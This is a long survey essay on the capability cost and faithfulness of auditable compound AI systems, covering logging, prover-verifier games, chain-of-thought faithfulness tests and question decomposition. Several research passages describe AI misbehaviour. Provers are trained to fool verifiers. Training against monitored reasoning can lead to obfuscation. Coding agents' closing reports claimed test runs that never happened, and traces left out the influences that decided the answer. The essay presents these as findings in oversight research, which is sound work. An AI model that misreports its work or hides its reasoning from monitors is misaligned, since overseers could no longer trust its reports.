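# The capability cost of making compound AI systems externally auditable

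## What is being compared, and how cost and faithfulness are measured

A compound AI system does a task through several interacting parts, such as a language model that plans the work, a retriever that fetches documents, a calculator, and a second model that checks the result. A monolithic model is a single trained model that turns a request into an answer without producing intermediate output that an outsider can inspect. The parts of a compound system must pass information to one another, often in plain text, so people outside the company that built it can in principle read these exchanges. External auditability is the degree to which such outsiders (regulators, customers, researchers) can establish from the record what a system did and why. Making a system auditable may reduce its performance. The auditability may also be partly illusory if the readable record did not drive the answer.

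Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) named compound AI systems in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an essay for the Berkeley AI research blog. They argued for these systems mostly on performance. In their illustration, tripling a model's training budget might raise its score on programming-contest problems from 30% to 35%, while a system that samples many attempts from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. Control and trust was one of their four reasons for building such systems, because a system can filter a model's outputs, attach citations or check facts automatically.

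Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L is the language models, C is the other components, and D is the design that connects them. Every large neural network has many parts, so the number of parts can't distinguish a compound system from a single model. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, distinguish them by training. They treat parts as one model if the parts learned together in one training run and exchange only internal representations. A mixture-of-experts network, which activates only some of its sub-networks for each input, can be either a single model or a compound system, depending on whether the component that picks the experts learned in the same run. The distinction is useful to an auditor because it identifies the connections between components, where something readable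 may appear.

### One question, two systems

In an invented example, an analyst asks whether Harrow Foods' operating margin improved between 2024 and 2025. The accounts show revenue of £400m and operating profit of £36m in 2024, a margin of 9.0%, and revenue of £450m and operating profit of £45m in 2025, a margin of 10.0%. A note at the back discloses that £9m of the 2025 profit came from selling a warehouse. Without that sale, the margin would have fallen to 8.0%.

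The analyst gives the accounts and the question to a monolithic model, which replies that the margin rose from 9.0% to 10.0%. The only records left are the request, the reply, a timestamp and perhaps a model version. An auditor can compare the reply with the accounts, or repeat or reword the question, but cannot tell from those records whether the model read the figures, recalled them from training data or overlooked the note.

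A pipeline gives the same misleading reply in more steps. A planner proposes to find revenue and profit for both years, divide, and compare. The retriever returns the income statement. One model extracts four figures, a calculator divides them, another model writes the reply, and a checker confirms that the numbers in the reply match the calculator's. Each intermediate output supports only some conclusions.

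| Artifact | What an auditor could establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The proposed steps, none of which covers one-off items | Why the planner omitted them |
| Query and retrieved page | Which pages reached the model, and that the note did not | Whether the writer used the page |
| Extracted figures | Whether they match the accounts | Whether the model copied them or recalled them |
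| Calculator call | The inputs and the result, by repeating the sum | Whether the writer relied on the result |
| Checker's verdict | What the check compared | Whether a failed check would have altered the reply |

The pipeline's auditor can find the mistake in a minute and identify where it entered, which is an advantage even though the two systems were equally wrong.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) gives a stricter account of what such a record must contain. It separates accountability (an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible), auditability (the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that) and auditing (the work of reconstructing events from the evidence). It argues that a defensible audit must establish five things: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who or what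 was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. A gap in any one undermines the verdict. Suppose Harrow's bank requires every figure to come from audited accounts and not from press releases. If the log omits the type of each document, the auditor cannot determine whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

### Five things with separate prices

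"The cost of transparency" covers at least five different choices, though people often speak of it as one quantity. A measurement of one choice is poor evidence about the others.

Of the ways to make a system auditable, recording what it already does affects performance least. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed, tamper-evident record. This requires no change to how the model solves problems. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A typical language-model response takes 1 to 30 seconds. Members of the same group built Aegis, so independent replication would help, but the order of magnitude is plausible for logging.

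Requiring a model to put its work in a readable form may reduce its accuracy if it would otherwise have reached the answer in a way it cannot easily write down. One version of this loss is called the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when training pushes it towards solutions that a weaker checker can verify.

A developer may also choose a different architecture, which can either reduce or improve capability. The Berkeley essay collected cases in which splitting up the work improved results. Schiestle and Imbrie collected cases in which developers merged a successful system back into a single model. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero also stopped learning from human games, so the score doesn't isolate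 the effect of merging. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that today's best pipeline will stay ahead of future single models.

Keeping a model's reasoning informative may also require a developer to forgo some kinds of training. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, cite evidence that training against monitored reasoning can promote obfuscation. The developer loses whatever improvement that training would have brought, and this loss is hard to observe because nobody releases the model that would have resulted.

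Finally, disclosure need not change a benchmark score. OpenAI's o1 model already writes a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, but OpenAI hides that text from users. Outsiders often cannot examine the model's internals instead. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many frontier developers share neither weights nor internal activations. A company that discloses gives up mostly secrecy, along with some of its customers' privacy.

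### Capability cost

For the choices that do affect performance, a definition is possible. Let S\*(B) be the score of the best system that anyone can run at budget B, and S\*<sub>aud</sub>(B) the score of the best auditable system at the same budget. Then

$$\text{capability cost}(B) = S^{*}(B) - S^{*}_{\text{aud}}(B).$$

The equal-score version fixes a score s and asks how much more money or time the auditable system needs to reach it:

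$$\text{extra budget}(s) = B^{*}_{\text{aud}}(s) - B^{*}(s).$$

Zaharia and colleagues describe a result in both forms, though for a different comparison. FrugalGPT, which routes each request among several models, outperformed the best single service by up to 4% at the same cost, or matched its quality at up to 90% lower cost.

Auditable systems are a subset of all systems, so the capability cost as defined can never fall below zero. Experiments do find pipelines that beat monoliths, but this means the monolith tested was not the best system available at that budget. Experiments compare particular designs, and a poorly built baseline on either side can greatly distort the measured cost.

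Comparisons need to account for the inference budget as carefully as the score. Google reported that its Gemini model scored 90.04% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by sampling 32 chains of thought per question. With ordinary prompting (five worked examples in the prompt), the same model scored 83.7%. The difference of more than six points came from how Google ran the model, but a comparison with a single call to a rival model would attribute it to the model itself.

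The capability cost also depends on what counts as auditable. Nian and colleagues define auditability through seven thresholds, such as the share of relevant actions recorded and how strongly the record is protected against tampering, but they give no empirical guidance on where to set them. Low thresholds make the capability cost small almost by definition.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Accuracy alone leaves out the reason for wanting an audit. Consider another invented example, with numbers chosen for arithmetic and not taken from any experiment. A monolith is right 80% of the time, and reviewers catch 10% of its errors. A pipeline is right 76% of the time, and reviewers, who can read its trace (the ordered record of its intermediate artifacts), catch 60%. Undetected errors are then

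$$0.20 \times 0.90 = 18\% \quad\text{for the monolith,}\qquad 0.24 \times 0.40 = 9.6\% \quad\text{for the pipeline.}$$

The pipeline is four points less accurate than the monolith but lets through about half as many bad answers. It needs to catch only 25% of its errors to match the monolith on undetected errors.

False alarms reduce this benefit. Suppose reviewers also reject 10% of the pipeline's right answers, because a longer record gives them more to object to, and 2% of the monolith's. Out of 1,000 questions, the pipeline's users receive 684 right answers and 96 wrong ones, while the monolith's users receive 784 right and 180 wrong. The error rates among the answers users receive are 12.3% and 18.7%. Whether the lower rate is worth 100 fewer right answers depends on how much harm an error does.

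Review time can reverse the result. If we again ignore false alarms and assume that a reviewer needs eight minutes for a pipeline trace and two for a monolith's bare answer, reviewing 1,000 answers takes 100 hours longer for the pipeline. The monolith's owner could use those hours to redo a random selection of the unflagged answers by hand. If redoing an answer takes 20 minutes and always exposes any error, the owner can redo 300 answers, which leaves about 125 errors, still more than the pipeline's 96. If it takes eight minutes, only about 42 errors remain, fewer than with the pipeline. The break-even point is around 13 minutes. A readable trace is therefore worth the extra review time when checking is much quicker than redoing the task, and how much quicker it is varies a good deal between tasks.

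Few studies measure how often people catch an agent's errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to judge finished runs of a web-browsing agent. For each run, participants saw one of three summaries of the trace and could consult the trace itself. Depending on the summary, they recognized 39% to 65% of wrong answers as wrong and 83% to 100% of right answers as right, taking roughly five to ten minutes per answer. The study was exploratory and each summary was used with different tasks, so the differences between summaries mean little, but a 60% catch rate looks optimistic. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. In a follow-up with a redesigned interface, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when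 they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Faithfulness and intervention tests

The catch rate also depends on whether the trace is connected to the answer. A reviewer who studies a retrieved page that the model ignored is checking something that had no effect on the answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. They test this by changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes as it should. They distinguish faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps themselves are sound. The Harrow pipeline's trace may have been perfectly faithful, since it showed that the pipeline relied on the headline profit, even though the reasoning was bad.

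An auditor could test that pipeline by editing the retrieved page so that 2025 revenue reads £500m. The margin then becomes 9.0%, and the reply should report no change. If the reply still gives 10.0%, the system must have drawn on something else, perhaps the model's memory of the published accounts, and attached the page as a source after reaching its answer, which is called post-rationalization. The auditor could also make a harmless edit, such as reordering the rows, to check that the answer stays the same, because a system that changes its answer after any edit would pass the first test even if it didn't use the revenue figure.

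Pan and Pan built tests with this three-part shape: the original task, an edit that should change the answer, and a placebo edit. They used artificial problems, including chains of arithmetic, so that a program could compute the correct answer after each edit. They also found a trap in the scoring. Some researchers run such tests only on questions the model answered correctly, and this changes the result by exactly

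$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)},$$

where C is 1 if the original answer was right and A is 1 if the answer responded properly to the edit. If the two tend to occur together, the filter inflates measured faithfulness. For the model GLM-5.3, on 1,000 tasks, the inflation was 7.4 percentage points. This is awkward for auditing in particular, because wrong answers are the ones an auditor most needs the trace to explain.

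Agents take many dependent steps, so an edit to one step has to carry through to the later ones. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the test by replacing one step with a contradictory one, rerunning everything after it, and comparing the final answers, which it formulates as an intervention on a causal chain. If the answer doesn't change, the agent may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the contradiction and repaired it, so the auditor has to read the whole rerun and not just the final answer.

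*RFEval* (2026) also requires consistency, meaning that the reasoning must support the answer as well as influence it. Readers can check consistency from the text alone, but not causal influence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, therefore separates "behavioral" faithfulness, which observed traces can support, from "mechanistic" faithfulness, which requires interventions to establish. Even interventions provide only a proxy because, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges, there is no gold-standard metric without independent knowledge of the model's underlying reasoning.

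### Ignored artifacts and omitted influences

A trace can fail by including an artifact that had no effect or by omitting an influence that did. Suppose the analyst had mentioned that Harrow's finance director was pleased with the year, and this remark tipped the model towards "improved". Every figure in the trace could be genuine and in use, but the trace would still omit the remark that decided the answer.

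Editing the artifact detects the first failure. To detect the second, researchers plant an influence and look for it in the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) takes the cases in which a planted hint shifted the model's answer to the hinted option, and counts the share whose reasoning acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{hint-influenced answers that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all hint-influenced answers}}.$$

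Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran both kinds of test on the same reasoning. With three small open models, the reasoning for at least 80% of hint-influenced answers didn't mention the hint. They then replaced that reasoning with an ellipsis. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the reasoning affected answers even when it left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the reasoning others call unfaithful is merely incomplete. Repeated sampling partly supports this conclusion. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time. When the hint was in metadata or was a visual mark on the right option, extra attempts barely increased the chance that a model would mention it.

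Their distinction between unfaithful and incomplete traces is sound, but it is of limited help to an auditor, who normally has one trace, not sixteen. A trace that omits a decisive influence is misleading whichever term is used. For auditing, faithfulness has to mean both that the artifact had the influence it appears to have had and that no decisive influence is missing.

### Executed steps and reported steps

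Some artifacts are operations the system carries out, while others only describe what it did or will do. The calculator call in the Harrow pipeline is an operation that ran. A sentence in the final reply such as "I also reviewed the notes to the accounts" is only a report, which the log of retrieved pages would show to be false. A plan is an operation if software executes it, but only a description if the model can depart from it.

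Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much these records differ in real sessions with coding agents. They compared the stated plan, the log of tool calls, and the agent's closing message to the developer. Across 5,115 sessions, the closing message referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message contained four claims. Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, and the further they departed from the plan, the more the closing message resembled the plan rather than the actual work. In one case the agent claimed that all tests passed, but the log contained no test run, only text searches through the test files. It is unclear how common such false claims are, because the language model used to judge claims agreed poorly with human judgments,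 and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from its figures.

An executed artifact, such as the output of a calculator call, is better evidence than a reported one, but only about its own step. It does not prove that the component writing the answer used the calculator's result.

### Why a complete log can leave the reasons unknown

Even if the Harrow log recorded every query, page, figure and verdict, signed and in order, it would show that the planner never requested the notes to the accounts, but not why. Most of the margin questions in the planner's training data may have needed only the income statement, or the remark about the pleased finance director may have made it less likely to look for bad news. The planner is a language model, and an outsider can't read anything between its input and its plan. Splitting up the task has replaced one large opaque step with several smaller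 ones.

Nian and colleagues concede that traces in general record what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies. Asking the planner to write down its reasons produces another reported artifact, which can fail in the same two ways. It is better to rerun the planner several times without the remark about the finance director, since its output may vary by chance, and see whether the notes now appear in the plan. That requires permission to run the system and change its inputs, which a copy of the log does not give.

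## Mathematical solutions written for a weaker checker

Someone who could not have solved a school math problem may still be able to check a worked solution, because the solution either follows from the given numbers or doesn't. This suggests training a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check, a more modest aim than explaining why the model behaved as it did. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* and found a trade-off with accuracy.

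For comparison, the researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the final answers to grade-school word problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Paid checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

### The prover-verifier game

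To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince a verifier, while a sneaky prover tries to write convincing incorrect ones. The verifier is a much smaller model that reads a problem and a proposed solution, then scores how likely the solution is to be correct. One language model plays both provers under different instructions. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of that model's pretraining compute.

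Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier learns from a mix of right and wrong solutions by the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.
2. The verifier then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the prover in both roles. A helpful solution with the right answer earns more the further its score lies above the average for that problem, and one with a wrong answer loses by the same measure. For sneaky solutions the signs are reversed. Any solution that scores no better than average receives a fixed penalty.
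3. The round ends when wrong sneaky solutions score as high as right helpful ones. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training mix, both models return to their initial weights, and the next round starts.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In an early round, it fooled the verifier by answering a question about lemonade sales with a discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". Two rounds later, in a question about painting some rooms, it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it charged for four gallons of paint rather than three.

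The game aims at two conditions. Write c(x, z) = 1 if solution z gives the right final answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score between 0 and 1. For a helpful prover h, the conditions are

$$\text{completeness:}\quad c(x,h(x)) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ v(x,h(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

$$\text{soundness:}\quad c(x,h'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,h'(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } h' \text{ in the same model family.}$$

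Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and convince the verifier each time. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution, including those from a prover trained to deceive it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that ideal players satisfy both conditions if and only if the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as it can.

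Real neural networks have no such guarantee, so Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the three attacks fooled versions from after the initial round within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the attacks kept working until round four. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced gibberish, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Better settings might have helped in those extreme cases, but these results suggest there is a limit to how much weaker a checker can be than the model it checks.

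### The legibility tax

In the main human test, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgments of solutions under the 45-second limit. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and more of them were correct. Readability to a small model carried over to people, which is encouraging because the game's training used no human judgments.

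The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The readable solutions were correct less often. Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the game-trained model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. This loss of about 20 points is the legibility tax.

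The readable model gives twice as many wrong answers, 40% instead of 20%, so it lets fewer errors through only if readers miss less than half the share of its errors that they miss with the other model. The main human results average over right and wrong solutions, so we can't tell from them whether the game achieved this.

Results from more recent models are mixed. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took correct reasoning traces from 12 open models, gave two small models progressively longer portions of each, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked second to last for usefulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The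 comparison makes a large, unavoidable loss of accuracy less likely, but it can't show how much any one model would lose if its developer trained it to be readable, because the 12 models differ in many ways besides readability.

### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so training it to be readable also constrained how it solved problems. They suggested training one model for accuracy and a second to make the first model's solutions readable.

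Kim and Lee built this version, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They train a solver only to get right answers and then freeze it. A faithful translator receives the problem and the solver's working, s, and writes a clean solution with the same final answer. A sneaky translator also receives the true answer, y, and writes a convincing solution with a different one. The verifier scores both. With τ for the faithful translator and τ′ for the sneaky one, the verifier's objective is to maximize

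$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\,c(x,\tau(s))\big) + \ell\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,c(x,\tau'(s,y))\big)\big],$$

where the loss ℓ is smallest when the score equals the truth. The verifier does best by scoring every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, whichever translator wrote the solution. The translators maximize

$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\,f(s,\tau(s))\big) + r\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,1-c(x,\tau'(s,y))\big)\big],$$

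where f is 1 if the translation keeps the solver's final answer and 0 if it changes it. The reward r is always higher for a translator that fulfills its role than for one that doesn't, and among those that do, it rises with the verifier's score. Kim and Lee also relax completeness, so that the verifier has to accept a solution only when its answer is right. A solver can then make mistakes and still be checkable when it is correct.

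These objectives conflict when the solver makes a mistake. The faithful translator must keep the wrong answer, and its reward rises as it makes that answer more convincing. Kim and Lee observe in their proof that both translators are then rewarded for tricking the verifier. In the actual training, they reversed the sign for such cases, so an above-average score lowered the reward. But a below-average score still brought a flat penalty of 2, which is larger than any penalty the reversal could produce with four samples per problem. A translation of a mistake was therefore rewarded most when it looked about as convincing as the others.

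Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, for the solver and the translators, and the even smaller Qwen2 1.5B for the verifier. They trained on about 16,000 grade-school problems and tested on 1,024.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Older game, one model solves and explains | 22.3% |

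The scores of the solver and the translated version differ by one problem, which is good evidence that translation need not reduce accuracy on this task. The gap to the older game is harder to interpret because Kim and Lee reproduced that game with some changes, and their single prover had to write its final proof without reasoning first. They acknowledge that the missing chain of thought could be another main cause of the low score. A fairer baseline would let a single model make private notes before writing its proof.

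The translator also uses extra computation. The solver and the translator can each write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per problem. With the same total budget, the solver alone could have made another attempt at each problem.

Kim and Lee have much less evidence that the translations are easier to check, and they ran no human study. They report that the outputs generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions. Both models are small and old, and the solver still failed 43% of grade-school problems. It is an open question whether a translator could do the same for a long and difficult argument.

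### What the translator preserves

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, as it did in 99.8% of test cases. This is a much weaker standard than an auditor's, which concerns how the argument influenced the answer. The translator is instructed to use the solver's exact reasoning, but the reward compares only the final answers.

In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. The trained solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator kept the multiplication but left out the addition and simply stated the answer as "168". The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers in nearly the same words and concluded "126". A reader can tell which solution is right only by doing the missing addition. This is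 a single example, but the training would allow such omissions because the verifier learns from labels on final answers, not on individual steps.

The translated solution can also leave out the solver's real reasons. If the finance director's remark had swayed the solver's answer about Harrow Foods, a translator could still take the headline figures from the accounts and write out two correct divisions, without mentioning the remark. This is post-rationalization by design, like a citation added after the claim was written. Kim and Lee eliminated the legibility tax by separating the explanation from the cause of the answer.

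Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish explainability, which gives an account of the model's reasoning, from legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution without considering how the model reached it. They also see an advantage in using a separate translator, because pressure on a model's own reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. A separate translator keeps that pressure off the solver's raw working, so an auditor with access to both texts could use the translation to check the answer and the raw working to investigate what produced it. A company that published only the translation would withhold the more informative text.

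A right answer can accompany a wrong argument even without a translator. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program could check every step. Although the training examples contained only valid reasoning, 31.6% of the models' right answers on problems harder than any in training came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a hurried reader could easily miss. The researchers also trained models on reasoning copied from unrelated problems. These models still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but none of their traces was valid.

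Puduppully and colleagues measured validity, and they point out that an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. Still, if right answers can accompany reasoning about a different problem, requiring a translation to keep the answer constrains its argument very little. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter requirement. A model again rewrites reasoning and must keep the original answer, but the new reasoning must also fit the answer that the original model gives when the question changes. A translation of the Harrow answer that mentioned only the two divisions would fail if deleting the finance director's remark changed the solver's answer.

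### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A sufficiently clever wrong solution can fool a neural verifier. *Self-Proving Models*, by Amit and colleagues, partly removes this weakness. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), it uses a fixed, hand-specified verifier that questions a trained model about each answer and must resist every possible prover, not just those that appeared in training. Formal proof offers a similar assurance for mathematics in general. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer.

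On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean rather than a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

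Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but a day was enough to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four grounds for certifying it:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
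- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. Together these precautions come close to meeting the full-strength soundness condition, and nobody had to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic.

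On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rewrite proves identical theorem statements and that six checking programs accepted it. Alpöge had already bet that most of the original was unnecessary, in remarks quoted by Landymore in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

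Sernau's version is a translation in Kim and Lee's sense, since it keeps the conclusion and reworks the argument. The short version doesn't need to follow the reasoning that led Claude to the original, because the checkers test each version independently. The translator's freedom to rework the argument was a weakness in an audit of the solver's reasons, but it does no harm when the only question is whether the theorem is true.

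People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also covers a large release of mathematics papers by OpenAI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed so. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was short, and experts had settled on it before the proof appeared. For other theorems, people may have to read thousands of lines of definitions to check the statement.

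The certificate also does not explain why the hypothesis is true. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, as quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Rubinstein had by then drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses that he had yet to write up from the Lean code. De Toffoli and Duede withhold the word "proof" for this reason in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reserving it for something that people can share, understand and learn from.

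Their objection is about what mathematics is for and doesn't cast doubt on the result. An auditor's objection is different. Even if a mathematician later wrote a lucid hundred-page proof that fully satisfied De Toffoli and Duede, it would not show how Claude found the idea, which sources it used or what it tried before.

### When checking the result is enough

A checked result is enough when someone can state in advance everything a good answer must satisfy and the checker tests all of it. Theorems meet this condition unusually well, but software often meets it only in part. A program proved to sort customer records correctly might also copy them to another server, unless the specification forbids it. For a question such as whether a company's performance improved, nobody can list in advance every footnote that might matter. The prover-verifier games also need known answers during training,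 which are available for school problems but not for many of the questions auditors care about.

An auditor may also learn little about one result by checking another. The models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on unrelated reasoning did well on short, familiar problems, but on harder ones they scored about as well as a program that always answers zero. Someone who checked only the easier problems would have badly overestimated the models' ability. This matters a great deal if a regulator approves a system after testing a sample, but less if a checker examines every answer before anyone uses it, as Lean can do with proofs.

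Some rules govern how a decision is made. Suppose a bank's solver refuses a loan because of the applicant's ethnicity, and a translator then justifies the refusal by the applicant's income and debts. If the figures are accurate and a lawful process could also have refused the loan, a checker who examined the justification would find no error in it. To detect the violation, an auditor would need to rerun the solver with only the applicant's ethnicity changed.

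## Questions split into parts that are answered separately

The bank could also withhold the applicant's ethnicity from the parts of its system that don't need it. A model call that receives only the applicant's income and debts can respond to ethnicity only through what those figures reveal about it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of isolation at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They measured accuracy and faithfulness on the same questions, so the gain in faithfulness can be compared with the loss in accuracy. Their model shared its base with Claude 1.3, which is several generations old, so the numbers are out of date.

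### Three ways to answer one question

One test question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered such questions in three ways:

- With chain of thought, it reasons step by step in ordinary prose and then picks an answer.
- With one-context decomposition, it writes a sub-question (when did The Shins form?), answers it (1996), does the same for Paramore (2004), and picks "yes". It does all this in one context, the text a model can see as it writes, so the original question stays in view.
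- With factored decomposition, one call reads the original question and lists sub-questions. Separate calls answer them, each seeing only its own sub-question. A final call receives the original question with all the sub-questions and sub-answers, and picks an answer.

Some sub-questions depend on earlier answers. To find the maiden name of the wife of basketball's all-time top scorer, the planning call writes "Who is the wife of" followed by a placeholder for the scorer's name. When the answer "LeBron James" comes back, the call fills in the name and sends the sub-question out.

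Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. Questions in HotpotQA and StrategyQA require several steps of reasoning, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA is about common misconceptions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | One-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning was corrupted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
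| Change in accuracy under biased prompts, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The 0.4-point accuracy gap between chain of thought and one-context decomposition amounts to about five questions and could easily be chance. The 4.2-point gap between chain of thought and factored decomposition is about fifty questions. When the model saw worked examples but answered without reasoning, it scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for answers without reasoning. It also needs several model calls per question, so with equal compute the accuracy loss would probably be larger than 4.2 points.

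### Corrupted reasoning

For the corruption test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model put a mistake into one step of its finished reasoning, regenerate everything after that step, and answer again. With chain of thought, the answer usually stayed the same. In one case, the model changed a step to say that people who see a full moon turn into werewolves, but still concluded in the later steps that nothing in particular happens.

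Not every mistake should change the answer, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that almost certainly should have. By that estimate, even with factored decomposition, the model kept the same answer in roughly half of those samples.

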